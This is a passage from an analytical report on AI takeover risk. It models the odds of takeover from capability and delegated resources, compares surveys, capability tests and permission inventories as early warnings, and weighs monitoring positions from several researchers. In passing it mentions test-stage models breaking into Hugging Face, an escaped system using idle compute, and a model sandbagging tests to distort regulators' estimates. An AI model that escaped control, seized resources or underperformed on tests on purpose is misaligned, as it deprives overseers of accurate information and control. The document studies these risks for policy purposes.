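| 5 | 30% | 30% | 100 | 1.0% | 76% |

In case A, good data on delegation would show the world moving steadily towards the threshold. At that pace, it would reach the threshold in another four years, which leaves time to respond. Tests of the AI systems would show no change.

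In case B, the threshold falls below 3% when q reaches about 32, a few months into the fourth year. Data on delegation would give no warning, because nobody has given the systems any more power, and only an estimate of q could show that the threshold was falling.

Even odds would be too late to start worrying. By the end of case A, the systems have a 30% chance of taking over, although they are still 20 percentage points below the threshold. To keep the chance below 10%, people would have to act after a year in case A and after about three months in case B.

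The two quantities can be compared directly by writing the chance of a takeover as odds, meaning the chance that it succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. If *a* is the AI systems' share of resources, then

odds = q × a ÷ (1 − a)

Doubling q doubles the odds, and doubling *a* very nearly doubles them while *a* is small. The effect of each on the odds therefore depends on how fast it grows in proportion to its size. The odds grow about eightfold in case A and 33-fold in case B.

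The share of American businesses using AI grew about 1.4-fold between November 2025 and October 2026. If real delegation grew at the same rate, its growth affected the odds about as much as a 40% rise in q would have. Nobody knows how much q rose in that time, but it could easily have risen by more than 40%, since time horizons double every four months, unless defenders gained as much from AI as attackers would have.

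### Lead time, reversibility, cost and access to data

Surveys of adoption give about six months' notice, because businesses predict their own AI use fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that use by the end of June matched this. According to TechInformed, in late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were by the second quarter of 2026. Predictions were less accurate in 2023, when businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

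More recent plans have slightly understated how many businesses would use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) says that between 20% and 23% of businesses expected, in surveys from December to early May, to use AI within six months. The share using it had reached 25% by November. Such plans also give notice only of the spread of AI in general. A manager needs only minutes to let an existing agent act without approval, and a supplier can replace the model inside it overnight.

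Capability tests can give years of notice if a system would need wide adoption before it became dangerous, since developers can test a model before anyone else uses it. If the system could take over from inside the lab, they might give only as much notice as the time between two tests.

Permissions are easier to take back than capabilities, at least at first. A company can disconnect an agent, but its researchers will still know how to build one, and rival developers may soon discover the same methods. Permissions become harder to take back as people come to depend on AI. After a few years, disconnecting the agent that runs a power grid might do more immediate harm than deleting a new model that nobody uses yet.

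Surveys take very little work. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) says the bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses in each round and the form takes about nine minutes. If 10% reply, businesses spend about 3,000 hours on each round, or 78,000 hours a year, roughly the full-time work of 40 people. An inventory of permissions would take far more work, because engineers would have to trace what each agent can reach and practise working without the agent, but it would cover far fewer businesses. Capability tests need scarce experts and a lot of computing power, though only a few leading developers make the models that most need testing.

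Nobody has all the data needed to estimate how close AI systems are to the threshold. Developers know the most about their unreleased models, while statistics offices know roughly how many businesses use AI. An AI company can see the requests that agents send to its models, but often not what happens afterwards. Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent, or tell whether the trades that Claude orders take place. The customer knows both, but may know little about the model. Someone would have to combine these records, and companies have commercial and security reasons not to share theirs.

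### Three positions on what to watch

*Watching capability first* makes most sense to people who think q could rise quickly, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to need very little from people. The AI companies' safety frameworks and OpenAI's proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability also follow this approach. It would detect case B if the tests were good enough, but it would miss case A, in which ordinary systems gradually take over the work of armies, banks and power companies. It would also miss growing dependence, since testing a model cannot show whether anyone still knows how to do the model's job.

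*Watching delegation first* is closer to the view of Narayanan and Kapoor. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They think the speed of development matters less than most people fear, because there are many steps between a new capability and its effects on society, and people can intervene at each one. They apply this even to AI that improves itself. They also believe that people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals, and that controlling it this way does not look especially hard.

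Monitoring based on this position would detect case A but miss case B. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against the position, because the models responsible were still in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running agents on networked computers is already a form of deployment, and that better precautions would have stopped them. That is reasonable, but monitoring would then have to cover developers' own experiments, which business surveys leave out. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider capability, and want to turn their public ranking of AI agents into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform whole fields.

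*Tying permitted delegation to measured capability* would combine the two. Carlucci and colleagues propose a rule like this for AI developers, requiring safeguards to always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Applied to society as a whole, it would lower the limit on delegation as AI systems improved. Under the linear rule, keeping the chance of a takeover at 10% would mean letting AI systems hold at most 10% of the world's resources at a q of 1, 1.1% at a q of 10, and 0.11% at a q of 100. Tying delegation to capability would have called for action early in both cases.

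The rule would also be the hardest to follow, because people want to give better systems more to do, and it would require them to take permissions away with each improvement. A power company could avoid some of this conflict by keeping an older model to run the grid and using the newest one only to look for flaws in a copy of its software. But its rivals and other countries might not do the same. Strict limits could also weaken the defenders if they kept loyal AI systems out of security work, and could leave more computing power idle for an escaped system to use.

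Even if everyone followed a rule limiting delegation, it would miss access that AI systems obtained for themselves, unless its limits took that access into account. The rule would also depend on an estimate of q, which no test provides and which a model could distort by deliberately doing badly on tests. Suppose regulators believed that q was 10 and allowed AI systems to hold 1.1% of the world's resources. If q were really 100, the chance of a takeover would be about 53% instead of 10%.
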